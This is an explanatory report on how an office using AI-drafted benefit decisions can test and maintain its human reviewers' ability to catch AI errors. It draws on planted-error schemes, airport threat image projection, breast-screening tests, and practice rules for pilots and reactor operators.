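
More errors give a clearer answer:

| What the office wants to show | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| A reviewer catches at least 90%, if she misses none | 29 |
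| The same, if she misses one | 46 |
| The same, if she misses two | 61 |
| A reviewer's rate has fallen from 90% to 75% | About 100 in each test |

The first three rows use 95% confidence. 29 is the smallest number of errors for which a reviewer with a true catch rate of exactly 90% has less than a 5% chance of catching every one (0.9 to the power of 29). The last row gives the office an 80% chance of detecting the fall, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, so the office would wrongly report a change one time in 20 if her rate had not changed.

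The rule of 29 errors without a miss is harsh on good reviewers. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors would pass less than a quarter of the time, and only about a third of the time if the test allowed one miss in 46. A harsh test may be right if the office wants proof that a reviewer is good enough before it relies on her alone, but if it only wants to find people who need help, it can use a shorter test and follow up the low scores.

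Measuring a reviewer's rate of false alarms also takes many correct drafts. If she wrongly rejects five of 100, her true rate could be between about 2% and 11%. A reviewer would have to judge 59 correct drafts without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that her rate is no higher than 5%.

With 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, Gan and Gan calculate a standard error of about 0.25 for d′ in their example, and it is about the same for the benefits office. A reviewer with a measured d′ of 2.49 could then have a true value from roughly 2.0 to 3.0. That score is clearly better than the less skilled team's 1.12, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer meets the required 2.32. Using 400 correct cases lowers the standard error in Gan and Gan's example to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and account for most of the uncertainty.

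Judging 200 claims at 20 minutes each takes 67 hours. No office will test every reviewer for nearly two weeks, but it can spread the cases across the team. If each of the 25 reviewers judges four planted errors and four correct drafts, the office gets 100 judgements of each kind, and each person spends less than three hours. The result measures the team's performance and is weak evidence about any one reviewer. The office should also use many different cases, because if everyone judges the same four errors, their answers show only how hard those four are. It will need somewhat more than 100 judgements to match the precision in the table, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

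### Announced tests, live tests and simulators

| Setting | What it measures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Announced test | What reviewers can do when they try | They check more carefully than usual |
| Unannounced errors in live work | What they do on an ordinary day | A planted error could reach a claimant |
| Simulator exercise | Whether the whole team can respond in time | Expensive, with few cases per person |

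An announced test is the easiest to run and the fairest to the people who take it. The office controls every case, can include some that reviewers must judge without the AI, and puts no claimant at risk. But because reviewers know to expect errors, a good score shows only that they have the knowledge to catch them, and they may not use it when they are busy with real cases.

Planting errors in live work measures that better, as long as reviewers don't know when it is happening. The office can still tell them that it runs such tests and what it does with the results. If it monitors them secretly, it could lose their trust and may break employment or data protection law. Unannounced tests can't easily include cases done without the AI, because reviewers will notice that its drafts are missing.

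In a simulator exercise, the team works in a copy of the live system with fictional claims. The office might switch off the program that flags doubtful drafts and announce a rule change mid-morning. It can then see whether reviewers find the errors, reach the right specialist and stop the payments in time. A written test leaves out most of these steps. But if a team gets through only six difficult claims in a morning, that is too few to estimate anyone's detection rate.

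An office new to this testing would do best to start with announced tests, because it can learn from badly written cases without harming anyone. Live tests are worth adding once the office can reliably intercept the planted errors.

### Keeping planted errors from doing harm

If a reviewer approves a planted refusal and the office sends it out, a family loses its benefit because of a test. AESIA's rule of keeping deliberate errors out of live systems is right where a single mistake could injure someone.

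For less dangerous decisions, the safest live test uses a fictional claimant. A reviewer may look the claimant up in the other systems she uses, so the office needs matching entries there. The payment system should automatically refuse anything with a test number, because a colleague who has to remember to remove the planted drafts will sometimes be away.

If the office plants an error in a real claim, it has to keep a separate copy of the original draft. As soon as the reviewer decides, the system should show her the planted error, discard her decision and give her the original draft to review. Only her second decision should be able to trigger a payment or a letter. The office should leave urgent claims out of these tests, since even a short delay could matter.

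Planted errors can cause trouble even when reviewers catch them. A reviewer who spots invented earnings may phone the claimant's employer or report a suspected fraud, so the message saying the error was planted has to appear before she can do either.

Somebody should check every day that the office can account for all the planted drafts, and stop the test if one is missing. The office also has to remove the planted drafts from its performance figures. It has to remove them from any data it sends to the supplier too, or the next version of the AI might learn from them.

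### Threat Image Projection at airports

Airports have the most experience with planting errors in live work. Threat Image Projection (TIP) is software that occasionally adds an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to what a baggage screener sees. For cabin bags, it usually adds the threat to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners of hold luggage often can't see the bags themselves, so the software can show them a complete image of a bag that doesn't exist.

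A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projected one. If it was, she has to examine the real bag again without it. She also gets a message if she misses a projected threat. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2020, bars the system from warning screeners that a projection is coming. It also requires the system to store each person's results for at least 12 months, and airports using whole-bag images must take reasonable steps to avoid showing a screener the same image twice in that time.

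In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data as a measure*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system projected threat images onto 2.9% of cabin bags. The researchers wanted to know how many projections it takes to tell better screeners from worse ones, so they measured the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between people rather than chance.

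While the average detection rate was below 90%, about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8. Reaching 0.8 took 159 projections per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last. The number rose because most screeners were by then catching nearly everything, which made it harder to tell them apart. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, and Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy ones when average detection approaches 90%.

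The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items hidden in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these in 1,184 covert tests. A screener whose score on projected threats (TIP) was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing. This is good evidence that planted errors measure the ability to catch real ones, although an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found such a link in only one of two datasets.

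Screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would stop 90% of real bombs. One reason may be that some projections look fake, a problem Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger examine in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Buser and colleagues cite a separate 2022 study in which screeners at an international airport thought about a third of the cabin-bag images looked unrealistic.

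TIP for cabin bags also doesn't measure false alarms properly. A screener who presses the button when there is no projected threat may have made a mistake or found a bottle of water that really is too large. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that the share of such alarms ranged from 0% to 19% among 333 cabin-bag screeners. A screener who presses the button often will catch more threats without being better at recognising them.

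Their second study covered 74 hold-luggage screeners, and half of its test images showed harmless bags, so false alarms were easy to count. It used harder images and always showed a given threat in the same position in the same bag. The researchers compared each screener's detection rate on odd and even days. After one month, the correlation between the two rates was 0.70, compared with 0.19 for the cabin-bag screeners, most of whom caught nearly every threat. The benefits office can follow the hold-luggage design by planting whole drafts, including correct ones with settled answers, and by avoiding errors that everybody catches.

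The office could not easily copy the airport's rate. Each reviewer handles about 400 drafts a month, so planting errors in 2.9% of them would give her 12 a month, and she would need nearly nine months to reach 100. The office would have to prepare about 290 planted errors a month, more than the 195 the AI makes. Reviewers would also encounter errors more than twice as often as before, which might make them more alert. TIP is partly meant to have that effect on screeners. But reviewers might become less alert again if the office stopped planting errors.

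### The PERFORMS scheme in breast screening

Breast-screening readers, like staff at the benefits office, see too few natural cases. According to *Look how far we have come*, an article on training readers, screening in high-income countries finds only about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women, and it can take several years of clinical results to judge a reader against national standards.

The UK supplements those results with an announced test called PERFORMS. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, explain that every UK reader has to take part. The scheme issues a set of 60 cases twice a year, with an unusually large number of difficult cancers along with normal and benign cases. In 2021 it added an optional set on features that don't require further tests, because false alarms were increasing. The scheme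 discourages trainees who are only passing through breast screening from taking the test, because the cases are deliberately difficult.

The test distinguishes between groups with different amounts of experience. Chen (2016) reported in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* that 59 new readers found 72% of the cancers in one set, while 726 experienced readers found 86%.

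Test scores are also related to performance in daily work. Chen, James and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test*, compared the scores of 452 readers with their results in real screening. Readers whom the test identified as poorly performing outliers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, about 9% fewer than the 7.9 found by the others. The difference is real but modest, so a low score is a good reason to look at a reader's work more closely, but weak grounds for removing her without doing so. The English screening programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* similarly calls for a yearly comparison of consultant radiographers' test results with their real-life figures.

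### Testing and rescreening for cervical smears

US federal rules require an announced test with much more serious consequences. Everyone who examines cervical smears for signs of cancer must score at least 90% on a yearly two-hour test of ten slides. Three pathologists must agree on the answer to each slide, and a biopsy must confirm those that show cancer or its more serious precursors.

Each correct answer earns ten points, but anyone who calls one of those dangerous slides normal loses five points, can score no more than 85, and fails. Someone who fails twice needs further training, and the laboratory must have their slides re-examined. After a third failure, they have to stop examining smears until they have had more training and passed another test.

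Ten slides are very few for decisions like these. If every slide counted equally, someone who is right 95% of the time would fail about 9% of the tests, while someone who is right 80% of the time would pass 38% of them. In 2005, the first year of nationwide testing, roughly nine in ten people passed at the first attempt. If everyone had been 95% accurate, chance alone could have produced that many failures. Retests protect good readers from bad luck, but they also give weaker readers another chance to pass.

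Before reporting results, laboratories must also rescreen at least 10% of the smears that each non-physician screener has judged normal. They choose some at random and others from women at high risk. Rescreening finds errors made in ordinary work rather than on artificial cases. But if a screener calls 5,000 smears normal in a year and 50 of them are abnormal, a random tenth would contain about five of the 50. That might be enough to raise concern about the screener, but the other 45 women would still get a wrong result.

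### Comprehension audits of AI-written research

Planted errors suit work that consists of many similar decisions. An AI company's research is harder to test this way, because one project may involve hundreds of AI agents and no two projects are alike. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors question the people responsible about what the AI has built for them.

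The auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They would study it without telling the team, then call a meeting with too little notice for anyone to catch up on what they had not understood. The meeting would last perhaps 90 minutes and resemble a thesis defence. The team would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI tools to find and display material, but not to produce answers. Each important part would need at least one person who could answer questions about it.

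A team could pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depends on the team's work until the team had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release its work. The team could appeal. The result could not count against anyone in a performance review, which should make people more willing to admit what they don't know.

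Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen audits would probably reveal at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

Samples this small can signal that understanding has collapsed, but they can't measure how far it has declined. If one of 17 audits fails, the true failure rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 30%.

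Nobody has yet reported a trial of these audits. The auditors would need to be experts themselves, with long access to a company's confidential work, and their grades would depend on judgement. Explaining a piece of work is also different from noticing that it is wrong. A researcher might describe an experiment fluently without having noticed that some of the test data leaked into the training data.

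Gan and Gan suggest planting that kind of mistake in AI-written research, along with reversed signs and unsuitable statistical tests, after experts have verified that the rest of the analysis is sound. A company could give researchers such an analysis before an audit meeting and ask whether they would approve it. The benefits office could in turn borrow from the audits by occasionally asking a reviewer to explain why a draft she approved that morning was right. She would have the file open, but the AI's reasons would be hidden.

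## Working out why errors were missed

The benefits office can't tell from a low score alone whether a reviewer lacks knowledge of benefits law, trusts the AI too much or has too little time. It can narrow down the cause by comparing her scores under different conditions. The three invented reviewers below all miss at least half of the errors planted in their daily work, but for different reasons.

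| Reviewer | Claims decided correctly without the AI | Planted errors caught in a test | Planted errors caught at work | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 50% | 50% | Deference to the AI |
| B | 45% | 40% | 40% | Missing expertise |
| C | 85% | 80% | 50% | Working conditions, or the rarity of errors |

### Deference or missing expertise

Reviewer A misses 50 of every 100 planted errors. She would have got about 15 of those 50 claims wrong on her own, so she misses roughly 35 because she accepts a draft she knew enough to reject. Reviewer B misses 60, and she would have got about 55 of those wrong on her own. Teaching A more benefits law would therefore prevent few of her misses, and persuading B to trust the AI less would prevent few of hers. The split is approximate because a wrong draft can also help a reviewer, for example by pointing her to a document she would have overlooked.

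*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) measured deference in a similar way. The researchers asked 66 law students to check debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. Some students, chosen at random, saw an AI assistant's recommendations. Where a recommendation was wrong, the researchers counted the cases that students with the AI misjudged but students without it got right. They found a few such cases for most of the legal requirements, although students with the AI still caught most of its mistakes.

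If an office doesn't know how staff score without the AI, it can easily mistake errors on hard cases for deference to the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted 61% of an AI's wrong suggestions on questions where the AI was unsure of its answer. The paper treats this as over-reliance, and some of it probably was, but many of these people would have got the answer wrong anyway. People who rejected the wrong suggestions were right only 29% of the time, and people with the AI did no worse on these questions than people without it.

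Chance can also make A and B hard to tell apart. If each reviewer judged 20 claims in each condition, A's true gap could be anywhere from about 8 to 62 percentage points, and B's could be as large as 36. The office should also check how often reviewers reject correct drafts. A reviewer who defers to the AI will reject few of them, so a high false-alarm rate is evidence against deference.

The kinds of error a reviewer misses can also suggest why she missed them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, notes that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. If A catches wrong figures but misses income the draft left out, she may be reading drafts without opening the claimants' files.

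### Good test scores and poor results at work

Reviewer C has the knowledge and uses it in a test, but not in her daily work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern among breast radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, where cancers remained about 1% of cases. Six of the hospital's 14 radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal screening but only 12% in the session.

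In the later session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed at work, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain those misses. The radiologists also raised slightly fewer false alarms at work. This would fit with the rarity of cancer making them more reluctant to report it, but the difference could be chance. They knew that the later session was a study, which may have affected how they read. Evans and colleagues still think rarity is the more likely cause, because radiologists should be more motivated when they believe the patients are real.

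Time pressure can have a similar effect. Worledge and colleagues audited 92 cases in which creditors had asked a Los Angeles court for judgment. The court had rejected none of them, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, and the files average 55 pages. Law students working without AI had up to ten minutes and a checklist. They rejected 73% of the cases with such defects, though only 11 of their reviews involved one, and they also rejected 18% of the sound cases. The court's attorneys probably knew at least as much about debt cases as students who had just had 80 minutes of training.

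To find out why C misses errors, the office can change one condition of the test at a time. It might cut the time to eight minutes a claim, if that is what reviewers get on the job, or plant an error in only one draft in 20. If her detection rate drops, that condition probably matters at work too.

A test can't easily reproduce a lack of authority, so the office should look for drafts that C questioned but approved anyway, and ask her why. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when reviewers lack the practical capacity to judge independently. It recommends checking their expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation. The EDPS checklist suggests looking for specific safeguards, such as a maximum workload per shift and the power to halt the whole system without reprisal.

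The timing of a test also matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after they saw an AI agent fail visibly, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but an office that tests its reviewers the morning after a well-publicised mistake may find them unusually alert.

### Lost skill or skill never learned

Some reviewers do well on routine claims but badly on non-routine ones, even without the AI. A reviewer who gets 90% of routine claims right but only 30% of non-routine ones doesn't need a general course in benefits law. But non-routine claims are harder for everyone, so the office should compare her results with those of people elsewhere who still decide such claims themselves.

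A score from before the AI arrived is the best evidence of whether a staff member has lost the skill or never learned it. If she decided 80% of comparable claims correctly then, she has lost it. Few offices will have such a score, so most will have to rely on work histories, which should record how many non-routine claims she has decided herself and when she last did so.

Recent practice is worth recording even for experienced staff. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* reports the test results of 905 mammogram readers. The ten who were reading no cases at work found 62.5% of the cancers. Those who read fewer than 20 cases a week found 75.5%, and those who read 20 to 50 found 84.4%, about the same as the busiest readers. Good readers may choose or get more work, so the figures don't prove that practice made the difference, but they suggest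 that an office should worry most about reviewers who do almost no unaided work.

The office can also compare staff who learned the job before the AI arrived with those who joined later. If the earlier group decides 75% of non-routine claims correctly and the later group 35%, the newer staff probably never learned to decide such claims. If both groups score 35% and outside experts do well on the same claims, the earlier group has probably lost the skill. This comparison is weaker evidence than a change in one person's score over time, because the people who stayed may always have been better than those who left.

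Seniority is a poor guide to who needs help to avoid deferring to AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested 140 radiologists and found that years of experience did not predict how much AI help improved or worsened their accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues found that experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but this is compatible with the result from Yu's team, who measured the overall effect of correct and incorrect AI predictions.

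### A change in the staff or in the AI

More wrong decisions may reach claimants even if reviewers catch errors as well as before. If the AI's errors in non-routine claims rise from 100 to 150 a month and reviewers still catch 75% of them, the number they miss rises from 25 to about 38. A manager who counts only the errors they miss might conclude that the reviewers have become careless.

Scoring the AI alone and the reviewers unaided on the same new claims shows whose accuracy has changed. If the reviewers' scores stay the same while the AI gets more claims wrong, the AI has become less reliable on current work. If the reviewers get worse and the AI does not, the problem is more likely to be the reviewers' skill.

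When both get worse, the new claims may simply be harder. The office can check by rerunning the AI on the claims from the previous test. If its score is the same as before, the system probably hasn't changed and the new claims are harder. If it does worse on the old claims too, the supplier has probably changed the system. This check fails if the supplier has used the old claims to train the AI.

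The test has to be fairly large to reveal a silent failure of the AI. The office would need about 290 claims with settled answers each time it ran the test to have an 80% chance of noticing that the AI's error rate had risen from 20% to 30%.

Where a program flags doubtful drafts, the office can also estimate how well reviewers use the flags. In Gan and Gan's model, the squared d′ values of independent sources add up. Reviewers with a d′ of 2.0 and a program with a d′ of 1.5 should together reach 2.5, because 4 plus 2.25 is 6.25, the square of 2.5. If they reach only 2.2, the square is 4.84, so reviewers are gaining 0.84 of the 2.25 the program could add. They may be deferring to the program, or they and the program may be catching the same errors. A pass or fail flag also gives reviewers less information than a graded score, which could explain part of the shortfall.

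### Changes in scores that mislead

A retest needs new cases that are as hard as those in the first test. *Radiologist Self-training*, a study of Australian mammogram readers, met both conditions by using equally difficult test sets and leaving out repeat readings.

Low scorers also tend to improve on a second test without help, because some of them were unlucky the first time. Suppose a team averages 75% and its five lowest scorers average 55%. If half of the variation in scores is due to chance, those five should average about 65% on a retest without any training. An office that had sent them on a course might credit the course with the ten-point gain. It can avoid this mistake by comparing them with similar low scorers who have not yet taken the course.

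This effect, regression to the mean, can also create false evidence of deference. If the office picks the reviewers with the best unaided scores, some will have been lucky, and their scores with the AI will look low by comparison. Yu and colleagues showed how strong the effect can be. When they used the same cases to measure radiologists' unaided errors and their benefit from AI, the weakest radiologists seemed to gain the most. When they used separate cases, the link was no longer statistically significant. The benefits office can likewise choose reviewers by their scores on one half of the unaided claims and measure the gap using the other half.

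Feedback from one test may change how people approach the next. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists found 11.4% more cancers after a training set with immediate feedback, but their specificity, the share of healthy women they cleared, fell by 18.5%. One overall measure of accuracy also fell, but another, which accounted for where they located the cancer, rose. An office that counted only the errors its reviewers caught would see a result like this as a clear success and miss the rise in false alarms.

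Results from daily work can help show whether a change is real. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* linked 41 readers' test results to changes in how many cancers they found at work. Readers who found more cancers in the test tended to improve more at work (a correlation of 0.69). Readers who cleared fewer healthy women in the test also tended to improve more, so some of the improvement may have come from recalling more people.

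Departures can lower a team's average catch rate without anyone losing skill. In a team of 25, five specialists might catch 90% of errors and the other 20 reviewers 70%, an average of 74%. If newcomers who catch 50% replace the specialists, the average drops to 66%. When weak reviewers leave, the average can rise, which may hide a decline among those who stay. The office should therefore report the average for the whole team and, separately, for the people who took both tests.

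Even an accurate average doesn't show who is at work on a given day. If only three of the 25 reviewers understand cross-border claims, and five reviewers work each shift, about half of the shifts will include none of those three unless someone plans the rota around them.

An organisation with many offices can avoid several of these problems by introducing the AI one office at a time, in random order. Gan and Gan propose this design because the offices still waiting for the AI show what would have happened without it.

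### Acting on the diagnosis

| Diagnosis | What to do first | What is unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to the AI | Have reviewers form a view before they see the AI's answer | More teaching in benefits law |
| Missing expertise | Send the affected claims to someone who can judge them | Reminders to be careful |
| Too little time or authority | Reduce caseloads, or back reviewers who reject drafts | Retraining |
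| Errors too rare for reviewers to expect | Plant errors in live work, or add a second check | A longer announced test |
| A less reliable AI | Take the affected claims away from it until it passes a new validation | Retraining reviewers |
| No expert on some shifts | Change the rota, or hold difficult claims for an expert | Raising the team's average |

For missing expertise, a refresher course suits a reviewer who has lost a skill, but not one who never learned it.

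To reduce deference, the office could also show reviewers the AI's evidence without its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this with people checking facts, on items where the AI was relatively unsure. When the AI's hidden judgement was right, people who saw only its evidence and search results were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance. A reviewer like B might gain less, because she has to understand the evidence to use it.

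### A record for the auditor

An auditor should be able to recalculate the scores and see why the office preferred one explanation to another. The record should include:

- the test claims, the agreed answers and how the office divided the claims between conditions;
- each reviewer's decisions, reasons and times, with or without the AI;
- the version of the AI and its own answers to the same claims;
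- caseloads, rotas, arrivals and departures since the last test;
- the rule for interpreting the scores, written before anyone saw them;
- the other explanations the office considered and its evidence against them.

The office should keep records of daily work alongside the test results. The EDPS recommends logging every override, documenting how often operators disagree with each other and auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%. The office can replace names with codes and store the key separately, so that an auditor can follow one person's scores over time without knowing who that person is.

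### Fairness to staff

Employment law limits how an organisation may test its staff, and the rules differ between countries. In France, employers must tell employees in advance how they will be assessed, keep the results confidential and use methods that suit the purpose, according to French Business Law's *Article L1222-3 of the French Labour Code*. Service-Public's *Employee Assessment*, a French government page, adds that companies with 50 or more employees must first inform and consult the works council, which represents staff.

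These rules don't prevent unannounced tests. A French restaurant dismissed an employee who had taken payment from a mystery customer (a tester posing as a diner) without giving a receipt. He called the scheme an unlawful trick because staff did not know its real aim, according to FGTA-FO's *Veille juridique FGTA FO du 1er au 14 septembre 2023* (2023), a trade union's legal digest. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), accepted the evidence. The employer had works council minutes that mentioned the number of visits, and a staff notice that explained the scheme's purpose and how it worked. France's national bar council, the CNB, draws the general rule that staff and their representatives must know about a monitoring scheme before it starts.

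A French benefits office could similarly tell reviewers that it plants errors in live work, without saying when. But the ruling doesn't make every test result a fair basis for discipline. Failing to hand over a receipt breaks a simple rule, whereas even a competent reviewer will sometimes miss an error in a difficult claim.

Across the EU, the GDPR also applies to test results that identify a person. That person can ask for a copy of the results, and the office can't collect them for training and then freely reuse them to decide whom to dismiss.

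A practical reason to fix the system before judging individuals is that reviewers who expect punishment have an incentive to hide mistakes and memorise test cases, which makes the results less useful. The EDPS checklist calls for failures to trigger "systemic reviews, not scapegoating", starting with a root cause analysis.

If organisations don't work out why an error was missed, they may blame the person closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title's term for people who take the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

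One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them drew attention away from the poor control-room design and from managers who had left a recurring fault unrepaired.

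A reviewer who has to approve hundreds of AI drafts a day may be in a similar position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day, and argues that her approvals are evidence of badly designed oversight. Under the GDPR, the organisation remains accountable for how it uses personal data, no matter who gave the approval. The same work notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviews its output.

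A reviewer who has enough time, knowledge and authority but approves drafts unread is still responsible for the errors she misses. She is not a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over. To find out whether the reviewer or her working conditions explain the missed errors, the office can give the same drafts to several of her colleagues under the same workload. If most of them miss the errors too, the office should change the conditions. If they catch nearly all the errors, and the gap persists over many claims, the office has fair grounds to ask her why.

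## Keeping and rebuilding expertise

Once the benefits office knows which reviewers have lost skill, it has to help them regain it and keep their colleagues from losing theirs. Staff can decide some claims without the AI, record their own view before seeing the AI's draft, rotate between tasks, practise on simulated claims and study past errors. Juniors also need to work out some claims themselves under supervision.

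All of these methods take staff time, and the evidence for them is thin. Most of it comes from short experiments or from aviation and medical training. There appears to be no long trial showing that any of them keeps reviewers able to catch an AI system's errors.

### Deciding some claims without the AI

The most direct way to keep a skill is to keep using it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI regularly do the underlying task without it, partly so that an organisation always has someone who understands the work. In the benefits office, the system would withhold the AI's draft for a share of claims, and a reviewer would decide those from the file.

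Practice without the AI takes up the time that the AI would have saved. In Gan and Gan's model, organisations that economise give up practice before training, because the first units of training are cheaper. A manager with a tight budget may likewise send reviewers on a course instead of giving them practice, but the accounting firm's internal training did not prevent its loss of skill.

Recent practice predicted how well airline pilots flew by hand, which is a good reason to expect practice to help reviewers too. But doctors at the Polish colonoscopy centres still did nearly half of their procedures without AI, and their detection rate in those procedures fell anyway, although AI may not have been the cause. So nobody yet knows what share of their work the benefits office's reviewers need to do without AI to keep their skills.

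The choice of claims matters as well as the number. If the system picks them at random, only one in 20 will be non-routine, and reviewers will mostly practise what they already do well. They also need feedback, because a reviewer who never finds out that she applied the wrong country's rules may keep doing it. After deciding a claim, she can open the AI's draft, and a specialist can settle any difference between the draft and her decision.

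Rotation is another way to organise unaided work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task to prevent fatigue and over-reliance, though they report no trial of their own. A reviewer might spend one week in eight deciding claims without AI drafts. A full week is easier to schedule than withholding single drafts, and her colleagues can see that she needs more time, but seven weeks is a long gap between practice sessions.

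### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can also write down her own decision on a claim before looking at the AI's draft. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment. It is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a suggestion they see before forming a view. The office still benefits from the AI on that claim, because the reviewer investigates wherever the two answers differ.

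Writing a proper first answer before seeing the AI's draft takes nearly as long as deciding the claim unaided. The office can save time by asking reviewers to answer only the part of the decision where the AI tends to go wrong, such as which country should pay a family's benefit. A reviewer in a hurry may enter a guess and wait for the draft. Specialists can detect this by checking a sample of first answers, which also lets the office track what its staff can do without the AI.

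Some experimental evidence suggests that this method reduces deference. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs that made people think before they got an AI's help, including one in which they had to decide first. Across the three designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. They also liked these designs less, so the office should expect complaints. The experiment didn't test whether the designs made people better at the task months later.

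Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting people choose whether and when to see the AI's output. Reviewers can then still work unaided, but those who most need the practice may be the ones who look at the output immediately.

### Simulated claims and past errors

Simulation gives people practice with cases they rarely meet. The office could give every reviewer ten practice cross-border claims in a month when only two real ones arrive, and immediately tell her what she missed. No claimant has to wait or is harmed by a mistake. The main expense is preparing realistic files and agreeing on the answers, though the office can reuse cases from old tests.

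Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation with deliberate practice (repeated work on a specific skill, with feedback) taught doctors certain skills better than traditional clinical training. This is good evidence that the method teaches defined skills, but weaker evidence that a set of exercises can replace the variety of ordinary work. Gan and Gan say each organisation has to assess this for its own tasks.

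Predictable exercises can also teach people to pass the exercise rather than to catch errors. A 2013 NASA study gave pilots abnormal events in the scripted form common in airline training, and then in less predictable conditions closer to a real flight. What the pilots had practised in training did not necessarily carry over. Similarly, a reviewer who knows in advance that an exercise is about seasonal earnings will look for that issue. The office should therefore mix the topics, sometimes leave out the warning that a claim is unusual, and include correct drafts to help keep reviewers from simply learning to reject more.

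Reviewing past errors is the cheapest method. Once a month, the team could take three mistakes that reached claimants and work out what in the file should have revealed them. Staff learn where the AI goes wrong, and the EDPS reports that seeing a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. The effect may wear off quickly, as it seemed to in the experiment with AI agents. Reading about a mistake also gives staff much less practice than deciding the claim, so these reviews seem best for updating people who already have the skill.

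### Practice minimums in regulated work

Some regulators set a practice minimum, which is the amount of recent hands-on work a person must have done to be allowed to perform a role. Employers in these cases can't decide for themselves how much practice is enough.

| Role | Minimum recent practice | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power reactor operator | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | 40 hours of shift work under supervision |
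| US airline pilot | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Three more under a check pilot's supervision |
| US mammogram reader | 960 examinations in 24 months | Up to 240 examinations under supervision |

The most detailed rules are those for reactor operators, in sections 55.53 and 55.59 of title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (*Licenses*). Operators must regularly perform the job on shift, not just hold a licence. After a lapse, they must complete 40 hours that include a complete tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over between shifts, and the plant must certify that their qualifications are current. At reactors that don't generate power, such as research reactors, operators need only four hours a quarter to avoid a lapse.

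Most shifts at a reactor are uneventful, so operators get little practice with emergencies on the job. The standard requalification programme therefore lists events that they must practise. They must practise some every year, including start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They must practise others every two years, including the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators can use a simulator if it behaves like their own plant. They must also pass a written examination and an annual operating test, and plants use the results to decide who needs retraining. The regulator can approve a different programme if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis of training needs.

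Section 121.439 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Pilot qualification*) requires airline pilots to make the three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they will fly or in a suitable simulator. A pilot who lapses must make supervised take-offs and landings, including one take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and one landing on instruments down to the lowest limits the airline is allowed. The supervising pilot can demand further manoeuvres before certifying the person as proficient. The rule doesn't specify how much of an ordinary flight the pilot must fly by hand.

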